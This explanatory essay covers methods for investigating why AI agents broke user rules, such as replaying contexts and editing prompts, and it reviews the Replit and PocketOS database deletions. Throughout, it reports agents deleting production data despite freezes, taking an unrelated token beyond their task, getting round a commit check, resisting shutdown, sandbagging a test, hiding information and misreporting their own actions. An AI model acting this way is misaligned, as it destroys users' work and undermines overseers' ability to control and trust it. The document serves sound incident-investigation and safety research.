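An agent that restates a rule before acting shows that it can retrieve the rule, but not that it will apply it. In *ICLWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of multiple-choice questions about the user's rule correctly before starting a computer task, yet succeeded in only 57.7% of the matching runs. With robots, the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%. A promise to comply isn't much better evidence. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a study of models that promise to follow instructions about process and then don't, found that models skipped a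 required step to mask personal data in 96% of sessions in one task.

A second standard is that the agent used the rule in its reasoning about what to do. This is closest to what people usually mean by knowing, since it connects the rule to the action. But the reasoning may be hidden or incomplete, so the lack of any mention of the freeze doesn't prove that the model overlooked it.

The third is that the agent's behaviour changes when someone removes the rule and runs the step again. This test works even when the agent's reasoning isn't readable, but it measures the rule's influence on behaviour rather than the agent's knowledge of the rule.

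Suppose Maya's agent writes in a status update at 14:40 that production is frozen until Monday. At 15:02 its reasoning is "Nothing in the code refers to orders_old, so I'll drop it." When investigators repeat the step many times, the agent drops the table in 60% of runs when the freeze is in the context and 95% when it isn't.

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| The freeze was in the context | Met |
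| The agent restated it | Met, 22 minutes earlier |
| Its reasoning relied on it | Not met |
| Its behaviour changes when the freeze is removed | Met |

The agent could recall the freeze, and the freeze made the deletion less likely. But there is no evidence that the agent connected the freeze with this table, so the deletion looks more like an oversight than a deliberate violation.

Suppose instead that the reasoning had been "The freeze is still on, but the clean-up is due today", and the agent dropped the table in every run, with or without the freeze in its context. The agent would fail the removal test, even though there would be much stronger evidence that it knew about the freeze. An investigator who required a change in behaviour as proof of knowledge would therefore clear an agent that had decided to ignore the rule.

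To say that an agent knowingly broke a rule, an investigator needs evidence from before the action that the agent recognised the rule as covering that action. If the provider returns no readable reasoning and the agent's messages don't help, the investigator can report that the agent had the freeze in its context and was able to repeat it, but not that the agent knew it was breaking the freeze.

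## Replaying a step to test what influenced the action

An investigator who has rebuilt the context for the harmful step can send it to the same model again. The model has no memory of the original run, so if the text is identical, it is in the same position as on Thursday at 15:02. The model's output is partly random, so a single replay reveals little, but a hundred give a fair idea of how often it takes the harmful action. The investigator then changes one thing in the context, runs another hundred replays, and compares the two rates.

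### Running the comparison

1. Send the rebuilt context to the same model many times, with the settings the harness used.
2. Record the tool call that the model requests each time, without executing it.
3. Count the requests that break the rule.
4. Change one element of the context and repeat.

If the rule was missing from the original context, the change is to restore it. If it was there, the investigator can remove it, move it or clarify it. In either case, the effect of the rule is

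effect = (violation rate without the rule) − (violation rate with the rule)

The investigator should decide what counts as a violation before starting the replays. In some replays, the agent may list the tables or take a backup at this step and drop the table at the next one. Counting only immediate deletions would miss those runs, so the investigator may need to let each replay continue for a few steps.

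Replaying the unchanged context also helps check the reconstruction. If the model never requests the deletion in 100 replays, the rebuilt text may be missing something that prompted it. But the deletion could also have been rare. If the model had a 3% chance of requesting it in each replay, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no requests in 100 replays.

### A worked example

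Suppose the one o'clock summary left out Maya's freeze. The investigator replays step 212 as it was, and the model asks to drop the table in 30 of 100 replays. After the investigator adds her sentence to the summary, the model does so in 2 of 100. The difference is 28 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates is

0.28 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 100) = 0.28 ± 0.09

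or roughly 19 to 37 points. Chance alone is therefore a very unlikely explanation, and since the two contexts differ only in one sentence, the missing sentence must have raised the risk of deletion. Chen's restoration test with GLM-5.1 used the same logic.

The replays can't show what the agent would have done on Thursday if the summary had included the freeze, because nobody can rerun that one random draw with the freeze restored. But we can use the deletion rates to estimate the freeze's effect in similar runs. Out of every 30 deletions without the freeze, at most 2 would also have happened with it, so the freeze would have prevented at least 28, or 93%. With samples of this size, the true figure could be as low as about three-quarters. The model also left the table alone in 70 of the 100 replays without the freeze, so losing the freeze made the deletion much more likely but not inevitable.

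Testing influences on rare actions takes many more replays. If the model dropped the table in 1% of replays without the freeze and 0.1% with it, an investigator would need roughly 1,000 replays of each context to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

### Choosing what to change

When the freeze was in the context and the agent broke it anyway, different changes test different explanations:

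| Change to the context | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the freeze | More deletions | The freeze was restraining the model, but not enough |
| Move the freeze near the end | Fewer deletions | Distance or later text had weakened it |
| Add "this includes dropping tables" | Fewer deletions | The model had read the freeze too narrowly |
| Add a tool result stating that "main-2" is production | Fewer deletions | The model was wrong about the target |
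| Add "the freeze takes priority over the clean-up" | Fewer deletions | The model was unsure which instruction came first |

A change can easily alter more or less than the investigator intends. Moving Maya's freeze to the end also makes it newer than her noon message about clearing out old tables, so the model may obey it because it now looks like her latest instruction. Removing the freeze may not hide it from the model, because the agent's own status update at 14:40 still mentions it. Replacing the rule with a neutral sentence of the same length is a useful control, because models sometimes respond to small changes in wording for no clear reason.

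The text that influences an action may not look like a rule about that action. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests explanations by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, in 26 of 30 responses misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return. Renaming the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because the system prompt told it to reply with no other text. Without that formatting rule, it pointed out that the file was missing.

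CHIVE runs between 5 and 15 such experiments for each behaviour. An investigator who tries that many changes will sometimes see a difference by chance, so the most promising change is worth testing again with a fresh set of replays.

Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation at $1 to $2, but investigating a long agent session costs more. At the price they give for Claude Opus, $5 per million input tokens, one replay of a 150,000-token context costs 75 cents, so 200 replays would cost $150 before any discount for cached text.

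### From the model's reasoning to an experiment

*Model Incrimination*, by Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, proposes a simple procedure for deciding which changes to try. The investigator first reads the model's reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading but is a good source of hypotheses. They then work out what each hypothesis predicts and test it by changing the prompt or the environment. The researchers practised on six settings in which models did something suspicious. Nobody knows the true cause in these settings, so the researchers looked for independent experiments that supported the same explanation.

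One setting involves Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The user asks it to set up an automatic check that looks for a certain kind of error whenever someone commits code, then to commit a small file. The existing code is full of such errors, so the check blocks the commit. Kimi can fix them all, or it can get round the check, which violates the user's instructions. It got round the check in 13% of runs. (Ten replays would miss a behaviour that common about a quarter of the time.)

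In its reasoning, Kimi often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. It also claimed that its own approach was more proper than the user's. So Kimi may have been avoiding effort, or it may have honestly thought it shouldn't fix the errors.

Two results suggest that Kimi took the shortcut to avoid effort, rather than because it honestly thought the errors should stay. The rate at which it took the shortcut fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors, which is expected if Kimi was avoiding effort. Kimi also never said the errors should stay when asked about the situation in the third person, as it sometimes should have if it believed that.

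They then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would object. They let it choose how broadly a reviewer would check its work, where a narrow review would miss the workaround and a broad one would find it. If Kimi had something to hide, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after using the workaround than after doing the job properly, but it didn't.

This is weaker evidence than the effort test. Kimi might have suspected a test, failed to understand what the choice implied, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real. They found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but they say this doesn't show that there was none.

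An investigator can use the same approach in Maya's case. If the agent dropped the table because the clean-up was due that day, it should drop the table less often in replays where the deadline is next week. If it thought it was on the test copy, changing the deadline should make little difference.

### When several causes overlap

Singh and Kroiz describe more cases in a post. In one, they had Kimi K2.5 improve an email to investors. The model read company files showing that the company's main client used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar, and it added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. This rate fell to 35% when they removed the ethically troubling details, and to about 3% only when they also removed several other reasons for adding a warning.

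The company's location affected the rate, but stronger reasons had hidden its effect. The rate was 65% with the company in Myanmar and 59% with it in Sweden, a difference within the margin of error. After the researchers removed several of the other reasons, the same change reduced the rate from 19% to 3%.

The same thing could happen with Maya's table. Removing the code comment "old tables, safe to drop" might change nothing while her noon message is still in the context, because either one is enough to make deleting the table seem reasonable. An investigator who tested them one at a time could conclude that neither mattered. AISI dealt with this in its large study by switching its 12 features on and off at random, so the data covered many combinations.

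The email case also shows why the model's own explanation is a poor substitute for an experiment. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors in 100% of the runs where it gave a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in 84%. Yet removing the ethical content had by far the largest effect. When the researchers made the model choose, its ranking was better, and it most often put human rights first.

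### The shutdown tests

The best-known example of a clarification changing how an alarming result was interpreted is the set of tests in which models disabled a shutdown mechanism and continued with their maths problems.

A replay has to keep each instruction in the system or user message where it originally appeared, because its placement can affect whether a model obeys it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some of which, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with shutdown. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, some models did so in up to 97% of trials. The models were consistently less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. OpenAI's order of authority, which ranks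 system messages above user messages, would suggest the opposite.

An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown still leaves it unclear whether that takes priority over finishing the task. Gerson and Aditya report in *how to design environments for understanding model motives* that once other researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the models no longer resisted it, even when they learned that they would be wiped and replaced.

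This result makes a survival drive a less convincing explanation and shows that the original behaviour was poor evidence of a model determined to survive. It doesn't rule out a survival drive, because a firm enough order might stop a behaviour whatever its cause. The model may still have reasoned that being shut down would prevent it from reaching its goal, then given more weight to the new order. Someone who worries about that kind of reasoning won't be reassured that one sentence can override it in one setting.

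A better-designed change removes the ambiguity without ordering the model to behave well. Aditya and Gerson did this with a maths test in which DeepSeek R1 deliberately scored badly in 60.5% of runs. The documentation said that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have some of its knowledge removed. This gave R1 an apparent motive to fail on purpose, but its reasoning showed that it often took the text as a hint that the user wanted a low score.

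In one version of the fix, the researchers took out the phrase about deployment and moved the consequences to a change log. According to the log, the policy still applied, but models weren't meant to see it. R1 still had the same reason to fail, but the apparent hint was gone. R1's rate of deliberate failure fell to 4.2%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to 0%. The researchers didn't tell either model to do its best, so a new instruction can't explain the change.

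For Maya's freeze, adding "the freeze takes priority" resembles the shutdown clarification. Removing an ambiguous line from the clean-up ticket while leaving the freeze as it was would be closer to the maths test. If both changes stop the deletions, the case that the agent was confused is much stronger than if only the first does.

### What limits replay

A model on a company's servers can rarely repeat a step exactly. Part of the variation is deliberate, because a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the outputs of commercial services still vary at that setting. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that the older model gpt-4o-mini, tested at temperature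 zero, gave different outputs to the same prompt about a quarter of the time.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains the main reason that replaying the same step can give a different output. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which makes the totals slightly different because of rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ too. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices, doesn't prevent this.

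Whoever runs the server can make a model's output exactly reproducible. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls this a tractable engineering problem, though the known methods slow the server down. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that an open-weight model produces the same output every time if it runs one request at a time with a fixed seed. For other models, the paper reports how often the replay matches the recorded action.

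Rates can still be compared despite this variation, because it affects both contexts. The investigator should keep the original temperature. Setting it to zero would mostly show the model's most likely reply and reveal very little about how often it deletes the table. It also makes sense to alternate between the two contexts, so that if the provider changes something on its servers halfway through, the change affects both sets of replays equally.

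A retired model is a more serious problem, because replaying the context on its successor tests the successor, which may handle the freeze differently. A provider may also update a model, or the text it adds to each request, without changing the model's name, so replays on a commercial model should happen soon after the incident. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can still run it years later.

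Replaying a single step doesn't require outside services, because the context already contains every earlier result. If the replay continues past the first action, the agent's new commands need responses, and the real database no longer has the table. The investigator can restore a backup to an isolated machine or have another language model invent plausible results. Invented results can be subtly wrong, for example by listing a backup that never existed, and the agent may then act on information it didn't have on Thursday.

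The investigator's changes can also make the agent suspect a test. An exact copy of the original context can't create that suspicion by itself, because the model has no other information with which to tell the replay from the original run. Any suspicion must come from the changes, from simulated results, or from something that already looked artificial in the original run.

Aditya and Gerson distinguish between a model that notices its situation seems artificial and one that works out what the test is measuring and adjusts its behaviour. The second is more damaging because the model can then behave well just for the test. In the investor email case, Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs and behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. An investigator can make the same comparison, though it won't reveal suspicions the model doesn't write down.

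### Finding the point where the run turned

Replaying only the harmful step can miss a decision that the agent made much earlier. The investigator can restart the session repeatedly from each of several earlier steps and count how often the agent deletes the table. Suppose it does so in 5% of runs from step 120, 6% from step 160, and 55% from step 190. Something between steps 160 and 190 made the deletion likely. A few more restarts can narrow it down to a single tool result or a line in the agent's plan.

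The same method can test the effect of the model's own reasoning, where a few sentences can determine the outcome. In a guessing game, Kimi K2.5 cheated by reading the answer from a file in 6 of 99 runs. When Aditya and Gerson took the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those six runs and had the model continue from there, it cheated in 25 of 29 new runs. A replay of Maya's case must therefore begin before the reasoning that led to the delete command. Otherwise, the model may drop the table almost every time, with or without the freeze.

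They also tested single sentences. DeepSeek R1 had found a note from an earlier copy of itself, which admitted to making a test too easy so that nobody could properly assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 hid this from the user in 46.9% of runs, compared with 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead.

R1's reasoning often mentioned being the same model as the note's author. When the researchers had R1 write a different sentence in place of each such mention, the rate fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. So these sentences had some influence, but much less than the author's identity. The note may also have affected R1 in ways that its reasoning didn't state.

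An investigator can also measure how each passage changes the probability of the exact command the agent issued. For example, if "drop orders_old" has a probability of 30% with the code comment in the context and 3% without it, the comment was a major influence. This method needs no random sampling, so it can detect effects on actions too rare to count in repeated runs. But it covers only one wording of the command, and the model might have deleted the table with a different one.

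These methods need different kinds of access:

| Method | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Replaying a step, or restarting from an earlier one | The same model, through its normal service |
| Changing sentences in the reasoning | Readable reasoning, and a way to make the model continue from an edited version; in practice, usually an open-weight model |
| Measuring the probability of a command | Token probabilities, from the provider or from the weights |
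| Examining internal activations | The weights, or the provider's help |

### Evidence from inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks these down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular reply:

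attribution ≈ −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *a* is the activation at one token, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *d* is the direction that represents the feature. The gradient *g* measures how a small change in the activation would affect the loss, which is lower when the reply is more likely. A feature gets a high score if it is more active than usual and makes the reply more likely.

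They generate good and bad replies to the same prompt and look for the features whose scores differ most. Because the formula is only an approximation, they then strengthen or suppress those features to see whether the model's behaviour changes. In a model trained to give false health information, the top feature was linked to outraged and extreme language. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased misaligned replies by 53%.

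Replays provide data for this kind of analysis. In the worked example, the same context produced 30 replies that drop the table and 70 that don't. Someone with access to the model's weights could look for features that distinguish the two groups, perhaps one related to test environments.

Reading the activations alone has been less useful for finding causes. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They then gave it one of three tools that describe a model's activations. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone, and the same was true when models from two other companies made the predictions. The tools' descriptions usually included both the relevant text and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's descriptions explicitly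 stated that connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

These behaviours were mostly simple, and the tools may do better on more elaborate ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. The tools have also helped uncover hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. But in a blog post on the work, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive. They also note that investigators often take readings after the model has acted. A sign of "deception" at that point could mean that the model recognises what it has done, not that it intended to do it. For Maya's table, only readings from before the delete command can be evidence of what the agent meant to do.

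The same researchers trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved considerably. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first models' behaviour just as well, so the first models seemed to be learning from the examples rather than from special access to their own workings. It is therefore best to treat an agent's account of why it dropped the table as a hypothesis to test.

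### Whether models have motives

Words such as "laziness" and "intent" may not fit a language model. A model could hold one belief at one point in the text and a different one a few words later. One part of the network could drive the deletion while another represents it as wrong. The underlying model could also influence the assistant that users talk to in ways that never appear in the assistant's reasoning. If so, the question of what the agent really wanted may have no answer.

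Singh and colleagues accept much of this and try to avoid depending on the answer. They define a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. Calling Kimi lazy in this sense means that it takes more shortcuts as the work gets longer, which anyone can check, and makes no claim about what Kimi experiences. AISI similarly recommends describing models in terms of beliefs, goals and perception, because models do cognitive work on complex tasks whether or not that work resembles human thought.

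The reply works well for behaviour that recurs. It is harder to apply to a single deletion, because an agent that drops a frozen table in 2% of replays shows no obvious pattern to explain. An investigator could look for a pattern by varying the deadline, the wording of the freeze and the importance of the table. If the rate stays near 2% across these changes, there may be no motive to find, and the most accurate description available may be that the agent occasionally drops frozen tables.

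## Two database deletions: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database behind an app that Jason Lemkin was building, even though he had ordered a freeze. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Afterwards, both agents quoted rules they had broken, and much of the coverage treated these statements as confessions. An investigator would want to see the text each model received before it acted, but that text isn't public.

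### Nine days with Replit's agent

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was using Replit's agent to build an app around a database of business contacts.

- **10 July:** Lemkin starts the project, according to Rebholz (2025), in *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*, who puts the total time he spent on it at over a hundred hours.
- **12 July:** He blogs about the experience, as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) notes.
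- **Day 8:** By now he is complaining of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", according to Tom's Hardware.
- **17 July:** He and the agent rewrite the app's core pages.
- **17 or 18 July:** The agent deletes the production database.
- **18 July:** Lemkin reports the deletion on X. The post, which Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces, says the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes".

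Lemkin doesn't seem to have watched the deletion happen. In *Replit AI Coding Tool Causes Data Loss Despite Instructions*, beardyw quotes a post in which Lemkin wonders whether Replit deleted his database "between my last session and now". The harmful step could therefore have come at the end of one session or the start of the next, and the context might have been quite different in each.

The agent ran a database push command, according to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*. Such commands usually change a database's structure to match a definition in the code, which can involve dropping tables. The agent may have expected a routine update.

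The agent may also have been wrong about which database it was changing. Lemkin's site, SaaStr, calls the mixing of production and development data the biggest problem. The agent had direct access to production during development, and Lemkin hadn't realised that the preview and development versions of his app shared one database. If the agent's context didn't include this, the agent lacked a fact as important as the freeze.

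The agent later said it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. If so, the database already looked empty before the agent ran the push, and the agent may have thought there was no data to lose. An earlier command may also have already removed the data, in which case the push wasn't the harmful step.

### What Lemkin had ordered

SaaStr describes repeated explicit instructions, including eleven warnings in capitals. Lemkin presumably typed these into the chat. The agent said that replit.md, the project's instruction file, contained two rules, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and a requirement to show all proposed changes first. So the freeze was probably in both places, though the evidence that it was in the file is the agent's quotation. A copy of replit.md from that day would be much better evidence.

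Lemkin and the agent rewrote core pages the day before he reported the deletion, so a total freeze can't have been in force throughout that day. A ban on changes without permission fits the facts better, since Lemkin could have approved the page rewrites without allowing anything else. If that was the rule, the deletion broke it unless he had also approved a database push, and no account includes such an approval.

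The permission rule also covers databases, because it bans changes in general, not just code changes. Reports often use the broader phrase "code and action freeze". Tom's Hardware quotes it from the question Lemkin asked after the deletion, so it isn't good evidence of how he worded the original order.

### What the agent said afterwards

Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze, and it said yes. As in the OpenClaw inbox deletion, the question restated the rule, so the answer doesn't show that the freeze was in the agent's context when it deleted the database.

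Other evidence supports some of the agent's statements and contradicts others. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but that he recovered the data. Vanlightly adds that he recovered it by running the rollback against the agent's advice.

| What the agent said | What other evidence there is |
|---|---|
| It had deleted production data | Replit's chief executive confirmed this |
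| A rollback would not work | Lemkin got his data back |
| It had destroyed "months of work" | Lemkin had started the app about a week earlier, though some of the contact data may have been older |
| It had panicked at empty query results | None |
| It had broken a freeze | Lemkin had ordered one, but his question had just reminded the agent of it |

The agent's first report is the most puzzling. According to Hackaday, it said that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared the data since Lemkin last logged in. If the push command and its result were still in its context, the agent had little reason to write that, unless it was being evasive. Perhaps the command had dropped out of the context, or Lemkin had opened a new chat. If so, the agent pieced together its later admission from logs, files or Lemkin's accusations, which makes the admission even weaker evidence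 of what it knew when it acted.

Lemkin drew a similar lesson. He told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim about the deletion instead of relying on it.

### Was the freeze in the context?

The public record doesn't show whether the freeze was in the model's context when the agent ran the command, so the verdict is undetermined.

There are decent reasons to think the freeze was still in the model's context. The agent had received eleven warnings, and a recent one could still have been there word for word. The instruction file, replit.md, may have been a second source. Replit states in its documentation as of October 2025 that the agent automatically reads this file when it processes a request and includes the contents in the context. If that was already true in July, and the file already contained the rule, the model probably received it.

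But in the forum thread *Replit.md fundamental issue*, several users report that the agent overlooks the file, and one suspects that a token limit sometimes keeps it out of the context. Another tells the agent to read the file at the start of every new chat. These users can't see what the model receives, so they can't tell whether the agent never had the file or had it and disregarded it.

Replit's agent can also edit the file. In *Agent 4 keeps deleting important info in replit.md*, a user complains that important content keeps disappearing, despite a line at the top forbidding any changes. That thread concerns later versions of the agent, but it is a good reason not to trust a copy of the file made after the event.

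More than a hundred hours of work would almost certainly overflow a single context window, so the harness must have shortened the history, or Lemkin must have spread the work over several chats. The accounts of the incident don't describe how Replit's agent handled long histories in July 2025, so we can't tell which of the eleven warnings were still in its context when it deleted the database.

The full request that Replit's harness sent to the model at the step that produced the push command would settle the matter. If Replit kept that request, it is on the company's servers. Lemkin's own copy of the conversation may not have survived the recovery, because a rollback discards later database changes "and AI conversation context", according to Replit's documentation as quoted by The Stack. Anyone in Lemkin's position could avoid this risk by copying the conversation before restoring the data.

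Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that the company had heard "the 'code freeze' pain loud and clear". Fortune lists three changes:

- automatic separation of development and production databases
- improvements to rollback
- a planning mode, then still in development, in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code

These measures would help whether the model had lost the freeze instruction or ignored it, so they don't reveal which one Replit suspected. According to TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database*, Replit also promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem investigation. The investigation could have settled which it was, but later accounts don't cite any findings from it.

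### One request to Railway

The PocketOS deletion happened on 24 April 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. Jer Crane, the company's founder, posted a long account on X the next day. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes these events:

1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the test version of the software.
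2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
3. It went looking for an API token, a key that lets software act on an account. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single "volumeDelete" request. The volume held the production database, and its backups went too.

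The whole deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.

Railway confirms the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab prints the same command and explains that the token gave access to everything in the account. The agent had used an older route into Railway's system, which deleted volumes immediately. Deletions made through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, and Railway has since added that delay to the older route.

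Crane writes that Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious. Either way, Crane didn't know that this token could delete a production volume, so the project's files are unlikely to have contained a warning for the agent.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). ABC asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Live Science asked Anthropic for its article *'I violated every principle I was given'*, but neither article includes a reply from either company.

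### What the quoted rules forbid

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted two rules. One was a profane order never to guess. The other began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and made an exception for commands that the user explicitly requests. Crane says the rules are consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules, but doesn't specify which text came from which source.

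The second rule covers Git and gives a forced push and a hard reset as examples. A request to delete a Railway volume isn't a Git command. The agent argued that the reason for the rule applies even more strongly to deleting a volume, because that is far worse than a forced push. This is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but the agent offered it only after the deletion. Beforehand, it may have read the rule as applying only to Git.

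The order never to guess does cover the action, since the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. But the order is too general to show an agent when it has checked enough. Someone who had read only these two rules would know to be careful, but not that deleting a staging volume was forbidden.

PocketOS may have had a stricter rule. Crane mentions explicit safety rules in the project's configuration but doesn't quote them in the post. Their wording may be recoverable, because project rules are stored in a folder inside the project and can go into version control, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *All my rules were deleted*.

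### Why quoting a rule later proves little

Crane's question started a new step with a new context, and the rules could have entered it at that point in at least three ways:

- The harness may have attached them to the question. According to the forum thread *Cursor crashing in my Mac*, Cursor sends a user's personal rules with every message.
- A rule may have loaded late. Cooperative Computing Lab's *Cursor Rules in Research Computing* explains that Cursor's rules, like Claude Code's, can be limited to certain paths or file types.
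- The agent may have opened the rules file to answer the question.

A model that quotes a text accurately very likely had that text in its context when it wrote the answer. To tell whether the text was also there at the time of the deletion, an investigator needs the transcript between the deletion and the answer. If the harness only added to the context after the deletion, the agent opened no rules file, and nothing new arrived with Crane's question, then the quoted text must already have been in the context when the agent sent the deletion request.

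If the rule about Git commands came from Cursor's system prompt, as Crane's comparison suggests, the harness probably sent it to the model at every step, including the deletion. We can't infer this for the project rules, because we don't know how PocketOS had set them to load.

Cursor's settings screen also can't establish which rules the model received. In July 2025, a Cursor user used a proxy to read what the editor was sending to the model. The user's report, *User Rules from prior versions appended to Conversation Summary as context*, describes old rules appearing in the conversation summary when the settings showed none. As in the Replit case, the record to ask for is the request sent to the model.

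### Other clues in Crane's account

Futurism points out that Crane's version depends heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. Still, parts of it suggest what to look for.

The volume's identifier is the most useful of these. The agent had to include it in the request, so it must have found it somewhere, most likely in a file or a tool result. If that source labelled the volume as production, or listed it under both environments, the agent had the information it needed. If the source contained only a string of letters and numbers, the agent's guess about staging is easier to understand, although deleting the volume on a guess was still reckless.

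By Crane's account, the agent decided on the deletion first and then looked for a token to carry it out. Nobody had given it the token it found for this job. An agent that has to take a token from an unrelated file has good reason to suspect that it is going beyond its task, whatever rules are in its context. However, Crane's order of events may come from the agent's own explanation, and only the transcript can confirm it.

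Crane doesn't say how long the session had lasted or whether Cursor had summarised its history. If the session was short, everything loaded at the start was much more likely to still be in the agent's context.

The post also mentions an earlier Cursor case. In December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then immediately ran more commands. The acknowledgement shows that the instruction had reached the model before it acted. This is much better evidence than exists for the Replit and PocketOS cases, where no acknowledgement from just before the deletion has been published. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team attributed the incident to a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep agents from changing anything before approval.

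### Retellings to correct

Several errors about the two incidents have spread, and some would mislead anyone trying to work out what the agents knew.

- **Lemkin's data was gone for good.** Hackaday reported this, but he recovered it.
- **The Replit freeze was in the code's comments, and the agent added 4,000 fake records to fix a mismatched count.** Code Pipelines tells it this way. The better-supported locations for the freeze are the chat and replit.md. Lemkin did speak of a database of 4,000 invented people, according to Audience Intelligence, and SFist (2025) reports that he accused the agent of fabricating data to cover up the deletion. But he was already complaining about fake data by day 8, so at least some of it came earlier.
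- **PocketOS lost its backups permanently.** Crane feared this when he wrote his post. Tom's Hardware later reported the recovery, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps separate copies offsite.
- **The PocketOS agent used an AWS key.** Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, makes this mistake. It was a Railway token.
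- **Anthropic operates Cursor.** This comes from Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, while Leib calls Cursor Railway's editor. The AI Incident Database lists Anysphere, Cursor's maker, separately from Anthropic, whose model Cursor was running.

The last mistake matters because Cursor, not Anthropic, supplied the harness, so Cursor is the company to ask for the request.

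### The two cases compared

| Question | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone give the agent the instruction? | Shown. Lemkin reports repeated orders, and the agent quoted one from replit.md. | Undetermined. The project had safety rules, but Crane's post contains none that forbids deleting storage. |
| Was it in force? | Shown, if Lemkin's account is right. No source mentions permission for a database change. | Undetermined. One quoted rule names only Git commands, and the other is very general. |
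| Was it visible? | Undetermined, though repetition and the project file make it likely. | Undetermined, though any rule in the system prompt was probably there. |
| Did it affect the action? | Undetermined. | Undetermined. |

The stored request would probably tell us more about the Replit case. Lemkin's order was clear, so finding it in the request would show that the agent ran the command despite having the relevant rule in its context. In the PocketOS case, finding both quoted rules in the request might not settle the main uncertainty, which is whether the agent believed the deletion would affect only staging, as it said. Replaying the step with an added line that identifies the volume as production would test that explanation.
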